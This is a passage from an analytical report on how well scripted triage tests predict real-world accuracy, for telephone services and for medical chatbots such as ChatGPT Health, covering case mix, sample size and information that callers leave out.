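Neither study included the full range of patients. The working group wrote 28 cases and dropped those that gave unclear answers or allowed more than one interpretation in a trial run. The study of real patients could not drop people for being unclear, and the operators filed 27% of them under a protocol called "unclear problem". It did, however, leave out people who arrived by ambulance, people referred by a doctor and some who were too ill to take part. The operators might have recognised many of these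 emergencies easily. The doctors' preference for the emergency department also did not always mean that the patient was in danger, because either service could have handled many of the problems.

### Audits of 1733 in use

The government introduced a revised version of 1733, and Schoenmakers, Delmeiren and colleagues assessed two samples of recorded real calls from 2018 in *The implementation of the nationwide out-of-hours phone number 1733 in Belgium* (2021). One sample came from the protocol for patients who were "unwell for no clear reason" (the new name for "unclear problem"), and the other came from 18 new protocols for primary care.

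| | Calls or patients | Right level | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings, "unwell for no clear reason" | 164 | 68% | 10% | 22% |
| Recordings, primary care protocols | 202 | 77% | 11% | 12% |
| Patients assessed by a general practitioner | 250 | 94.4% | 0.8% | 5% |

These rates of under-triage are well below the 26% from the simulation, but the use of real callers is not the only possible explanation. The guideline had changed, and the operators had received further instruction. The samples also came from protocols meant mostly for minor problems and excluded protocols for complaints such as chest pain, so they probably contained few emergencies. Most of the patients the auditors judged under-triaged should have had an urgent home visit instead of ordinary out-of-hours care, though two needed an ambulance. The auditors had also helped to develop the protocols.

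The general practitioners' figure of 0.8% is lower still, partly because they saw only patients who had reached their service. They did not assess callers who went to a hospital instead or whom the operator had told to wait until office hours. Like SALOMON's 3.1%, the 0.8% is a share of the patients sent to primary care, not of those who needed urgent care.

An earlier Belgian study suggests that an under-triage rate of about 10% is not unusual for real callers, even without specialised triage staff. In *Agreement on urgency assessment between secretaries and general practitioners*, secretaries at a general practitioner cooperative under-triaged 10% of callers and over-triaged 13%, judged against the general practitioners' own assessments.

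### Live and written cases in emergency departments

Researchers have compared written and live cases more directly in emergency departments, where the nurse can see the patient. In *Triage Tool Inter-rater Reliability*, Worster, Sardo and colleagues (2007) noted that most studies of agreement between triagers had used paper cases, and tested whether live patients gave a different result. The triagers agreed less about the live patients, and they generally rated the paper cases as less urgent.

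Medical Xpress' *Triage decisions differ for paramedics and physicians* (2012) reports that in a Turkish study of 731 patients, paramedics and emergency residents (doctors in specialist training) chose the same level for 47% of patients on a three-level scale and 45% on a five-level scale. The researchers considered this lower than the agreement seen with paper scenarios. However, a meta-analysis of emergency triage found the opposite, with substantial agreement on written scenarios and almost perfect agreement on live patients. Whether live patients are harder to agree on may depend on the scale, the staff and the scenarios.

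High agreement would not show that the triagers were right. Two nurses who follow the same faulty rule will agree perfectly and make the same mistake, and the operators who all chose the same protocol for the man with burns show how easily this can happen. Low agreement is more informative, because it limits how accurate the triagers can be. When two people choose different levels for a patient, at most one of them is right. If the Turkish paramedics and doctors were right about all of the 47% of patients they agreed on, and one of them was right about each of the other 53%, their average accuracy would be 47% plus half of 53%, or 73.5%. That is the maximum, and their actual accuracy may have been much lower.

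If triagers agree more on paper, as Worster and colleagues found, a test on written cases will make them look more consistent than they are at work. If they also choose less urgent levels on paper, as the same study found, the test will exaggerate how often they under-triage, provided that the correct level stays the same.

One possible reason for the lower levels is that a written case leaves out what a nurse would see. Considine, LeVasseur and Villanueva (2004), in *The Australasian Triage Scale*, gave emergency nurses 28 scenarios, half on paper and half on a computer with photographs of the patient. The nurses chose the expected level in 55.4% of cases without photographs and 66.2% with them, though some of this gap may be because the two halves used different scenarios. This omission matters less for telephone triage, where the nurse cannot see the patient either, or for a chatbot that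 receives only text.

Researchers can also connect written cases with real patients by using cases whose outcomes are already known. In *Reproducibility of the Manchester Triage System*, two emergency physicians turned real cases into 30 vignettes for nurses at four Italian hospitals. On average the nurses got nine of the 30 wrong, and more experienced nurses made more errors. The triage levels that an expert group chose predicted the patients' outcomes better than the nurses' levels did, which is some evidence that the errors were more than differences of opinion with the experts. The study does not show whether the same nurses would have made these errors with the patients in front of them.

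### Which way scripted tests err

SALOMON did somewhat better in scripted tests than with real callers. For 1733, results looked far worse in the scripted test than with real patients when the researchers graded on all six levels, but not when they used two. Written cases in emergency departments may exaggerate both the triagers' consistency and their tendency to under-triage. No fixed adjustment to a scripted score would predict performance with real patients.

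Results also vary widely between scripted tests. SALOMON and 1733 were both tested in the same country, using callers with prepared stories and triagers who knew about the test, yet triagers chose the right level in 93.4% of calls with SALOMON and 35% with 1733. SALOMON's users were experienced emergency nurses with 28 hours of training, and they had four levels to choose from instead of six. Among the earlier studies Morreel lists for comparison, nurses in New Zealand correctly referred 51% of the incognito callers who needed it, while Italian general practitioners made the right decision in 93% of 40 such calls. These gaps are larger than the likely difference between actors and real callers for SALOMON. Readers can therefore infer little about real patients from a scripted score unless they also know how the researchers chose the cases, how finely they graded the answers and how well they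 had prepared the people answering the phone.

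## Which cases are in the test, and how common they are in use

The best-known error rate for a medical chatbot comes from a test of ChatGPT Health. Mount Sinai announced in February 2026 that the tool had under-triaged more than half of the cases that physicians considered emergencies. The figure is correct for the cases in the test, but it is based on two diagnoses, and a different choice of emergencies would have produced a very different figure.

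### The ChatGPT Health test

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, started from 30 clinical scenarios in 21 areas of medicine. They wrote two versions of each scenario, one with only symptoms and medical history, and one that added measurements such as laboratory values and vital signs. They made 16 variants of each of the 60 vignettes by varying the patient's race and gender, whether family or friends played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care, such as a lack of insurance. Between 9 and 11 January 2026, starting two days after ChatGPT Health's launch, five team members entered the 960 prompts into its ordinary web interface, each in a new conversation.

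ChatGPT Health was prompted to choose one of four triage levels. Three physicians had independently set the correct level for each vignette from published guidelines, and they agreed closely (kappa 0.90). For 30 of the 60 vignettes, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The main results come from the other 30, which each have one correct level.

| Correct level | Scenarios | Vignettes | Responses | Right level | Under-triage | Over-triage |
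|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 4 | 8 | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| B: see a doctor within weeks | 4 | 8 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours | 5 | 10 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D: go to the emergency department now | 2 | 4 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The headline figure of 51.6% in the bottom row represents 33 errors in 64 responses about only two patients. One is a 36-year-old with asthma who has been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times. The other is a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes who has ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. ChatGPT Health advised the asthma patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 28 of 32 responses, and gave the diabetic patient the same advice in 5 of 32. The asthma case therefore accounts for 28 of the 33 errors, and whether that patient needed an emergency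 department is open to dispute.

Later papers have made the figure sound broader than it is. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* cites it as 52% of emergency cases, and Hua and colleagues cite it as 51.6% of clear emergency vignettes. The test had only four such vignettes. ChatGPT Health got both asthma vignettes wrong in most variants and both ketoacidosis vignettes right in most.

According to the published peer review, one of the journal's reviewers was also concerned about the small number of emergencies. In response, the team tested four textbook emergencies: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the wall of the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. The team collected these on 27 January, so OpenAI may have changed the model in the meantime. The reviewer commented that the two sets together made the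 model look better in emergencies than the paper had first suggested. Ramaswamy and colleagues agreed that the headline rate came from two conditions, mostly asthma, and added a sentence saying that nobody had tested whether the problem extends to other acute illnesses.

Pooling the two sets gives 33 errors in 192 responses, or 17%. This is a fairer summary of the emergencies tested than the 52%, but neither figure is a rate for real users, because no real group of patients has the mix of diagnoses behind it. Each diagnosis contributed 32 responses. The 52% is therefore the error rate for a population in which half of all emergencies are asthma attacks like this one and half are ketoacidosis. The 17% applies if each of the six diagnoses makes up a sixth of emergencies.

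The error rate would be lower still if emergencies included the 24 vignettes in the original test for which the physicians accepted either C or D, such as suspected appendicitis and bleeding in the upper gut. ChatGPT Health went below C in only 2 of 384 responses to these vignettes. Including them would give 35 errors in 576 responses, or 6%, but this rule is more lenient because it accepts advice to see a doctor within two days for these patients.

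### Why 64 responses are not 64 cases

The same reviewer pointed out that if the variants hardly affect the answers, the model has effectively faced fewer than 960 tests. Ramaswamy and colleagues accepted this. The variants were meant to test whether a patient's race or a relative's remark changes the advice, which requires keeping the rest of the case the same. They found one such effect in vignettes with two acceptable levels, where 13% of responses moved to a different level when a remark played down the symptoms, compared with 3% without it. But in the clear cases at levels C and D, none of the four changes had a statistically significant effect on under-triage.

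ChatGPT Health's 28 failures in 32 attempts are strong evidence that it had a problem with this asthma patient, but little evidence of how it handles emergencies in general. Similarly, measuring four people 16 times each would give good estimates of their heights but a poor estimate of the average height in their town.

Statisticians express the loss of information as an effective sample size:

effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

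Here n is the number of responses, m is the number for each vignette, and ρ is the intraclass correlation, which measures how alike the responses to the same vignette are. The effective sample size ranges from n, when these responses are no more alike than responses to different vignettes (ρ = 0), down to the number of vignettes, when they are always identical (ρ = 1). ChatGPT Health under-triaged the four emergency vignettes in 13, 15, 5 and 0 of 16 responses, which gives a ρ of about 0.62 and an effective sample size of 64 ÷ (1 + 15 × 0.62), or about six. The two versions of a scenario describe the same patient, and grouping the responses by diagnosis instead reduces the effective sample size to about three.

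With 64 independent cases, the 95% confidence interval around 51.6% would run from roughly 39% to 64%. Calculated from the four vignettes' separate rates, the interval runs from 0% to 100%. Even that interval would be valid only if the team had drawn the vignettes at random from all emergencies, which it had not.

The perfect score on textbook emergencies should be interpreted with the same caution. No errors in 128 independent cases would make an error rate above 2.3% unlikely, but no errors in four independent cases would be compatible with a rate as high as 53%.

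Telephone studies also reuse their cases. The simulation of Belgium's 1733 guideline, for example, reused its two urgent patients, but 12 operators took those calls, so the repetition gave some information about how operators differ. A chatbot's repeated answers all come from the same triager, so a larger test would have to include new cases to add much information.

### From a test score to a rate among users

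Researchers can combine error rates for different types of case into a rate for a population if they know how common each type is:

error rate among users = s₁e₁ + s₂e₂ + … + sₙeₙ

Each s is the share of users who have that type of case, and each e is the error rate for that type. The shares must add up to 1. The formula assumes that the chatbot makes errors on each type as often in real use as in the test, which may not be true. (Ramaswamy and colleagues call their error rates a likely lower bound for real use, but their argument is about how complete the information is, not about which cases occur.)

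Huibers and colleagues report that triage was safe, on average, for 97% of unselected real callers, 89% of highly urgent ones and 46% of simulated ones. A larger share of urgent cases can account for the fall from 97% to 89%, but not for the further fall to 46%. Suppose that one in ten unselected callers was highly urgent. The others must then have received safe triage 97.9% of the time, because 0.1 × 89% + 0.9 × 97.9% = 97%. If all callers were highly urgent, the average would fall to 89%, which is the lowest that any mix of the two groups can give.

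Something else must have made triage of the simulated callers less safe, and harder emergencies alone could in principle explain the difference. If a fifth of urgent real callers were as difficult as the simulated ones, and the services triaged all the others safely, they would have triaged about 89% of urgent real callers safely (0.2 × 46% + 0.8 × 100%). Nobody knows whether the scripts were that much harder than an ordinary urgent call, but "highly urgent" is a broad enough category that they could have been.

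The number of emergencies a chatbot misses depends on how many emergencies people bring to it and what kinds they are. The table applies the error rates from the ChatGPT Health test to 100,000 messages, using invented shares of each type of case.

| Emergencies per 100,000 messages | Missed if half are asthma and half ketoacidosis | Missed if all six diagnoses are equally common | Missed if 90% are textbook emergencies, 5% asthma and 5% ketoacidosis |
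|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52 | 17 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 516 | 172 | 52 |
| 5,000 | 2,578 | 859 | 258 |

The test results are the same in every cell, yet the number of missed emergencies varies by a factor of 500.

Another of the journal's reviewers doubted that emergencies matter much for ChatGPT Health, because people in a true emergency are more likely to call an ambulance than to consult a chatbot. This is plausible for a stroke or a severe allergic reaction, but if the emergencies people recognise are the same ones the chatbot triages correctly, they will bring it the ones it triages worst, and its error rate will rise. The last column has 1,000 emergencies, of which 900 are textbook cases. If 800 of those 900 people call an ambulance instead of writing to the chatbot, it receives only 200 emergencies. It still misses 52, because all the misses were among the asthma and ketoacidosis patients,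 so its error rate rises from 5% to 26%.

The mix also affects over-triage. For patients who could stay at home, ChatGPT Health over-triaged in 34% of responses when the vignettes included measurements and in 95% when they didn't. The published 65% is the average of the two, because the team wrote one version of each kind for every scenario. If only one in ten of these patients had measurements to hand, the rate would be 0.1 × 34% + 0.9 × 95%, or about 89%. This estimate rests on only four scenarios, but it suggests that the published over-triage rate may be too low for ordinary users, for the same reason that the under-triage rate may be too high.

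### How much scores change with the cases

Other tests have produced quite different results with other emergencies. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* reports under-triage in 23 of 415 emergency trials, or 5.5%. Those trials used different chatbots as well as different illnesses, so the choice of cases may explain only part of the difference. In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera blame the test's answer format rather than the model.

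In *AcuityBench*, Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested the same 12 models on cases from five sources, which allows a cleaner comparison. One source is HealthBench, a set of test conversations published by OpenAI, and another is patients' posts on a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions. Among the cases with one clear answer, 75% of those from HealthBench were emergencies, compared with 23% of those from Reddit. When the models had to pick one of four levels, they were right on average in 79% of the HealthBench cases and 61% of the Reddit cases. Linzmayer and colleagues attribute part of this gap to HealthBench's larger share of emergencies, because the models made the fewest errors on those.

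The models' ranking stayed largely the same when Linzmayer and colleagues left out one source at a time or gave the four levels equal weight. An unrepresentative set of cases may therefore have little effect on a ranking.

A different mix of cases does not always change the score much. In *SymptomAI*, a Google study by Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), 13,917 Fitbit app users described their own symptoms to a chatbot built on Gemini. The study also collected 1,509 conversations from a panel of the general US population. The two groups reported clearly different illnesses. Yet among those who had a diagnosis to compare, the chatbot's first five suggestions included the correct one for 77.7% of the Fitbit users and 72.6% of the panel. This can happen because the share of each type of case affects the score only if error rates differ between types. In the ChatGPT Health test, they ranged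 from 0% for the textbook emergencies to 88% for asthma. The SymptomAI figures also measure diagnosis, not triage, and a chatbot may name the right illness but misjudge its urgency, as ChatGPT Health did with ketoacidosis.

### What people ask chatbots about their health

To use the formula, researchers need to know how often real users bring each type of case to a chatbot. When *Nature Medicine*'s editors asked Ramaswamy and colleagues for data on actual use of ChatGPT Health, the team replied that none were available. In a September commentary, *Patient use of AI chatbots*, Hutnyan (2026) wrote that "next to nothing" is known about patients' own use of chatbots. This slightly understates what is known, because several studies have described the topics of real conversations, though not their urgency.

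The largest is Microsoft's *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026), which sorted more than 500,000 health conversations with Copilot from January 2026 into 12 categories. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* uses the same categories for 15,555 ChatGPT conversations donated by paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and reports how often an AI judge rated ChatGPT's replies high-risk. The Copilot percentages in the table come from eMarketer's *Microsoft launches AI-powered Copilot Health for patient data and insights* and, for emotional wellbeing, from Microsoft AI's *Health Check*.

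| Subject of the conversation | Share on Copilot | Share on ChatGPT, by country | Rated high-risk on ChatGPT, by country |
|---|---|---|---|
| General health information | 41% | 28–49% | 8–12% |
| Symptoms and test results | 11% | 15–18% | 33–40% |
| Existing conditions and their care | 8% | 12–16% | 40–48% |
| Emotional wellbeing | 3–5% | 2–17% | 23–34% |

The judge also marked down replies for problems such as unsafe doses, so the last column is not a rate of under-triage. But it shows why an overall rate is hard to interpret without knowing the mix of questions. In each country, between 21% and 26% of all the donated health conversations received a high-risk rating. That share would have been around 10% if people had asked only for general information, and well over 30% if they had asked only about symptoms.

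None of these categories corresponds to a level of urgency. About a third of the symptom conversations on Copilot, or some 3.6% of all health conversations, concerned new or unexpected symptoms. A few of those people may have been having a heart attack, and many probably had a cold. The general category may also include some emergencies. Costa-Gomes and colleagues note that people may ask general questions for personal reasons, and that their classifier puts unclear cases in this category.

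Other sources have the same gap. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025) analyses 11,000 real health conversations from public collections of chatbot logs for issues such as missing context and leading questions. In a 2026 KFF poll that Hua and colleagues cite, 41% of people who used AI for health information said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider. That is ten times the share of messages in *Directional AI Advice* that asked about seeking care, perhaps because people making this decision mostly ask about their symptoms. The poll does not show how many of them needed care quickly.

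Time of day offers only a weak hint. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found that questions about symptoms become more common in the evening and at night, when most surgeries are closed. OpenAI reports that seven in ten US health conversations on ChatGPT take place outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8 am to 5 pm. That is close to the share expected if people wrote at random times, since 63% of all hours fall outside that window, or 73% if weekends count as closed.

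Sexton and colleagues' percentages for NHS 111 imply that about 8% of calls were followed by a hospital admission within a day. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI gives a comparable figure for chatbot users. It would be unwise to apply the NHS 111 figure to them, because people ring NHS 111 when they want to know what to do about a problem, while a large share of health conversations with chatbots are requests for general information, help with insurance or a training plan.

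The companies could estimate the share of emergencies by sorting their logs by urgency, as Microsoft has sorted its own by subject. This would be difficult if emergencies are rare, because even a low rate of false alarms would inflate the estimate. If one message in 1,000 described an emergency, a classifier that caught every emergency but wrongly flagged 1% of the other messages would give an estimate about 11 times the true share.

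### Testing rare emergencies on purpose

Ramaswamy and colleagues gave the reviewers three reasons for including so many emergencies in the test, even though they are rare in use. First, OpenAI itself treats emergency referral as a main theme of HealthBench. Second, ChatGPT Health is open at all hours and does not turn urgent cases away. Third, missing an emergency can have severe consequences, so even rare failures do harm when millions of people use the product.

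The last reason is the strongest. An error rate counts every error equally, but a missed case of ketoacidosis can kill, while most unnecessary appointments waste some time and money. Someone who considers one missed emergency as bad as 1,000 unnecessary appointments would worry more about 52 missed emergencies in 100,000 messages than about 50,000 people sent to a doctor unnecessarily. A test meant to reduce harm should include a larger share of emergencies than real use does.

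A representative sample would also contain too few emergencies. If one message in 1,000 is an emergency, 960 randomly chosen messages would include about one, and finding 64 would take about 64,000 messages. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2026) shows how few rare cases test sets can contain when nobody plans for them. It classified 18,707 consumer questions from six public test sets and rated 73% of them low-risk. Only 73 questions mentioned suicidal thoughts, nine of them from the newer sets built around conversations or data from wearable devices.

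Rajkomar and colleagues want every test set to come with a description of its contents, much as a clinical trial reports who took part. They also criticise the existing sets for containing too little chronic disease, which accounts for 5.5% of their questions but 39% of visits to US doctors' offices. That comparison is less convincing, because people may ask chatbots about different problems from those they see a doctor about. If researchers published the mix of cases and the error rate for each type, others could recalculate the score for a different mix. A test with many emergencies could then still help estimate the score for ordinary users.

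The ChatGPT Health test also found a fault that a random sample would probably have missed. In one vignette about suicidal thoughts, a banner with a US crisis line's number appeared in all 16 responses. When the team added normal laboratory results to the vignette, the banner appeared in none. They wrote five more scenarios to follow this up. In ten of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, no response showed the banner.

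Researchers need many more cases to show that a chatbot is safe in emergencies than to show that it has a fault. To be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of emergencies, they would need to test it on about 300 different emergencies, drawn at random from those that users bring to it, and find no misses. The ChatGPT Health test, including the cases added in review, covered six diagnoses for which the emergency department was the only correct answer.

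## Complete case descriptions and information that has to be asked for

A vignette usually includes every relevant fact in a sensible order, whereas a caller mentions whatever seems important at the time and the triager has to ask for the rest. A chatbot also has to ask when a user's message leaves something out. A Dutch study in which callers held facts back shows how much can depend on the questions the triager asks.

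### What Dutch triagers did not ask

Derkx, Rethans and colleagues (2008), in *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling*, had trained lay people phone 17 Dutch out-of-hours centres incognito. Over 12 months, the callers presented seven scripted cases to each centre three times, making 357 calls in all. Of the country's 105 centres, 98 had agreed to take part, but the researchers did not tell the 17 that they had been chosen. The callers rang from their own homes between seven and nine in the evening, pretended to live in the area and recorded the conversation. When the researchers asked afterwards, none of the centres had noticed a fake call.

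Six of the cases formed three pairs. Both callers in a pair had the same complaint and gave the same answers to every question except one.

| Caller's problem | Answer that differed | Right advice | Calls ending in the right advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child with fever | (not paired) | Self-care | 100% |
| Adult with nosebleed | No bruises | Self-care | 96% |
| Adult with nosebleed | Several new bruises | Be seen this evening | 2% |
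| Adult with fever | No antimalarial drugs | Self-care | 94% |
| Adult with fever | Took antimalarial drugs irregularly | Be seen this evening | 22% |
| Vomiting child | No head injury | Self-care | 96% |
| Vomiting child | Head injury a few hours ago | Be seen this evening | 2% |

A panel of general practitioners drew up 9 to 15 obligatory questions for each complaint. A second panel checked the scripts and agreed on the right advice. The callers gave the answers only if the triager asked. In one case, a parent says that their son has just vomited and asks whether to give him paracetamol. Only a triager who asks about a head injury learns that the boy fell that afternoon, cried a lot and has a swelling on the back of his head. One of the 51 calls about this boy ended in the right advice.

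On average the triagers asked 21% of the obligatory questions, which would be about three of the 15 for the vomiting child. They gave the right advice in 58% of all calls, underestimated the urgency in 41% and overestimated it in 1%.

The 58% is a very weak measure of the triagers' skill. Four of the seven cases needed only self-care, so giving every caller self-care advice would have scored 57%. The triagers were right in about 96% of the self-care calls and about 9% of the others. (Derkx and colleagues also report that triagers correctly asked 17 of 153 callers to come in, or 11%, but the percentages for each case imply about 13.) Some of the 17 referrals may have been luck. In ten, the triager mentioned malaria tablets or a trip to Africa, but the researchers could find no clinical reason for the other seven.

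The pairs show that a triager can give the right advice without asking the necessary questions. A triager who did not ask about bruises heard the same story from both callers with a nosebleed and advised both to stay at home, which was right for only one of them. Derkx and colleagues conclude that nearly all the correct self-care advice in the study was at best an educated guess, because the triagers had asked too little to justify it.

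A vignette would have mentioned the bruises, so this error could not have occurred in a written test. An audit of real calls could miss it, because if nobody asks about bruises, the assessor never hears about them and the recording sounds like an ordinary nosebleed handled correctly. This may be one reason studies of real calls find less under-triage than studies with simulated callers.

However, the guess is probably right far more often in ordinary work. Three of the seven cases contained a hidden danger, and some members of the second panel thought the nosebleed with bruises was quite uncommon. The callers also had to withhold facts that a real parent might mention at once, such as a bad fall the same day. The researchers left out cases that needed immediate care, which earlier research suggests triagers handle well. The 9% therefore applies to moderately urgent problems that depend on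 one fact the caller does not volunteer, and would be a poor estimate for urgent callers in general.

Asking more questions did not reliably help either. One centre asked 42% of the obligatory questions, twice the average, but gave the right advice in only 52% of its calls. Only about half of the questions triagers asked were on the panel's list. With nosebleeds, they often asked about allergies or high blood pressure, which might explain the bleeding but do not help decide how urgent it is. Some triagers learned the decisive fact but misjudged it. One told the patient with bruises to see a doctor the following week because there might be something wrong with their blood. General practitioners phoned back six callers who had mentioned malaria tablets, and advised four of them to look after themselves.

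A triager who has guessed can still limit the harm by telling the caller which changes should prompt another call. The centres did poorly here too, giving 40% of the advice the panel had asked for on home treatment and when to ring back.

### Worry, wording and second-hand accounts

Real callers leave things out for reasons that a script rarely covers. In the studies Fotland and colleagues reviewed, operators said men, older people and people in rural areas tend to neglect or underreport serious symptoms. Some callers admitted exaggerating when they felt they had to justify the call. Others hid a mental health problem behind vague physical symptoms because they were ashamed of it. Operators who know that callers exaggerate and play down their symptoms become sceptical, which makes even an accurate description less useful.

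The way the operator asks also affects the answers. Callers who hear two questions in a row tend to answer only the second. Closed questions are good for settling a detail, but a yes-or-no question is hard to answer when neither answer fits. Some operators form an early idea of the problem and overlook whatever does not fit it, and some accept a diagnosis that the caller suggests. Most of this evidence comes from interviews and close analysis of small numbers of calls. One study in the review compared 26 calls that had led to malpractice claims with 26 similar calls that had not. In the calls that led to claims, the nurses listened less actively and checked less often that they had understood the caller. Callers also gave more medical information when nurses asked more open questions.

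*Impact of caller's degree-of-worry on triage response* (Gamst-Jensen, Christensen and colleagues, 2019) reports a Danish trial of whether it helps to tell the triager how worried the caller is. An automated system at Copenhagen's 1813 medical helpline asked callers to rate their worry from one to five before anyone answered. A computer then decided at random whether to show the rating on the call handler's screen. The researchers expected handlers who saw it to refer fewer callers for face-to-face consultations. Across 11,413 calls in early 2017, handlers referred 53.6% of callers when the rating was shown and 52.5% when it was not (odds ratio 1.05, 95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.14).

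Worry may still affect triage. Handlers in both groups could hear the caller's voice, and several told the researchers that they picked up worry from tone, pace and choice of words. Many overlooked the rating because it was in an awkward place on a crowded screen, and others did not trust callers to judge their own worry. An earlier study of 180 calls to the same helpline found that callers' ratings were associated with the triage decision. The trial also recorded only where handlers sent people, so it could have missed a change in the accuracy of their decisions.

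A chatbot that receives typed messages cannot hear tone of voice, so it depends more on the wording. In a limited experiment within the test of ChatGPT Health, remarks that played down the symptoms made the recommended triage level more likely to change for patients with two acceptable levels. However, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that 30 of the 32 responses that changed after a remark stayed within the range the physicians accepted. Of all 40 changes, including eight without a remark, only 21 were towards less urgent care. But the rest of the description was complete, so the model could weigh the remark against the symptoms. A user who believes a reassuring relative may never mention the symptoms.

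### Are the errors on complete cases a minimum?

One of the journal's reviewers objected that people send ChatGPT Health long, unstructured messages, and that nobody had checked whether the vignettes resembled them. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied, in the published *Peer Review File*, that their error rates are probably a lower bound on those in real use, because the vignettes were complete, organised and unambiguous. If the model under-triages half of the emergencies with such vignettes, they argued, it is unlikely to do better when people leave things out. They also conceded that only tests on real messages could show the direction and size of any difference. The final article drops the term "lower bound" and calls the test "conservative".

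The argument is sound for an ideal triager, who always makes the best use of the available facts. Learning more facts cannot make such a triager do worse on average, because they could ignore the extra ones. But a chatbot may use extra facts badly. Even for an ideal triager, the argument applies to the total harm from errors, not to under-triage and over-triage separately. A cautious triager who knows less may send more people to hospital, which increases over-triage but reduces under-triage.

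Comparing the vignettes with and without measurements partly tests the lower-bound argument. ChatGPT Health was right in 54.6% of responses without measurements and 77.9% with them, which seems to support the argument. Converting the percentages in the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* into numbers of responses shows where the gain came from.

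| Correct level | Responses in each group | Right, without → with measurements | Under-triaged, without → with | Over-triaged, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 64 | 3 → 42 | – | 61 → 22 |
| Doctor within weeks | 64 | 57 → 62 | 6 → 2 | 1 → 0 |
| Doctor within 24–48 hours | 80 | 54 → 69 | 1 → 1 | 25 → 10 |
| Emergency department | 32 | 17 → 14 | 15 → 18 | – |
| All | 240 | 131 → 187 | 22 → 21 | 87 → 32 |

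Measurements cut the number of over-triaged responses from 87 to 32 but left under-triage nearly unchanged. The comparison therefore supports the lower-bound argument only for over-triage.

Among emergencies, under-triage was more common with measurements (56.2%) than without them (46.9%). The difference is only three responses, and the confidence interval includes both benefit and harm from measurements. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma patient less often with measurements (13 of 16 responses) than without them (15 of 16). It sent the patient with diabetic ketoacidosis to the emergency department every time when it knew only his symptoms and history, but under-triaged him in 5 of 16 responses when it also had his measurements.

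His results met the diagnostic criteria for ketoacidosis, but his potassium, creatinine and oxygen level were normal. In several of the wrong answers, the model identified the condition and then cited the normal values as reassuring. This shows that measurements can make a chatbot less safe, but there are too few cases to show how often this happens.

Neither version of these vignettes resembles a confused message, because even the shorter ones listed symptoms and history under separate headings, in a clinician's words. The shorter ones therefore test only the effect of missing measurements, which is one of the ways real messages are incomplete. The prompt also required ChatGPT Health to choose a level even if it would normally ask questions first.

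For an urgent case that depends on one fact, a simple formula shows when the lower-bound argument works:

sensitivity among users = d × s₁ + (1 − d) × s₀

Here d is the share of users who tell the chatbot the fact, either unprompted or because it asks. The chatbot sends a share s₁ of patients to urgent care when it has the fact and s₀ when it does not. A test with complete vignettes measures only s₁. Suppose a chatbot refers 90% of vomiting children when it has been told about a head injury and 5% when it has not. If half of parents mention the injury and the chatbot never asks, its sensitivity is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 5%, or 47.5%. If its questions raise the share who report the injury to 90%, sensitivity rises to 81.5%. The vignette test would have given 90% in both cases, so the error rate it measures is a minimum for the error rate in real use.

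For the patient with ketoacidosis, s₀ was 100% and s₁ was 69%. If more such patients wrote without their test results, the chatbot would under-triage fewer of them, so the vignette with results overstates the error rate. Whether a vignette overstates or understates the error rate therefore depends on which facts people leave out. Leaving out an alarming fact, such as the fall, tends to cause under-triage, while leaving out a reassuring one, such as a normal blood result, tends to cause over-triage and may prevent under-triage.

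The formula also limits how much questions can raise the chatbot's sensitivity. If the vignette already includes an alarming fact, asking real users about it can at best bring sensitivity up to the test result. Questions can raise it further only if the vignette lacked something important.

### The same cases with people in between

Bean, Payne, Parsons and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, compared models working alone with people using the same models. They wrote ten medical scenarios and gave them directly to GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, collecting 60 responses from each model to each scenario. The model had to name relevant conditions and choose one of five levels of care. They then gave the scenarios to 1,298 members of the public, who decided what might be wrong and what to do about it. The researchers randomly assigned each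 participant to one of the three models or to a control group that could use any other source.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Participants using one of the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

Participants with a chatbot did no better than the control group at naming conditions or choosing the level of care. They did much worse than the models alone. Their average accuracy was at least 60 percentage points lower for naming conditions and at least 12 points lower for the level of care, where the models alone averaged 56.3%. The models alone were much weaker at triage than at naming conditions, so accuracy had less room to fall. The drop for naming conditions doesn't show that triage suffers as much.

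*Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, a commentary from a centre for diagnostic research at the University of California, San Francisco, attributes the fall to both the participants and the models. Participants entered incomplete information or misinterpreted the replies. The models sometimes gave too much weight to a single term or answered similar descriptions inconsistently.

Of the evidence discussed so far, this is the best support for the lower-bound argument, and Ramaswamy and colleagues cite it in their article. But Bean and colleagues scored the participants' decisions, so a participant who received the right advice and ignored it counted as an error, whereas the ChatGPT Health test scored the advice. Correct advice that users ignore should count as a failure when predicting what will happen to them, but not when measuring how often a chatbot gives bad advice. The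 overall percentages also combine under-triage with over-triage, so they do not show whether the models missed more emergencies when people used them.

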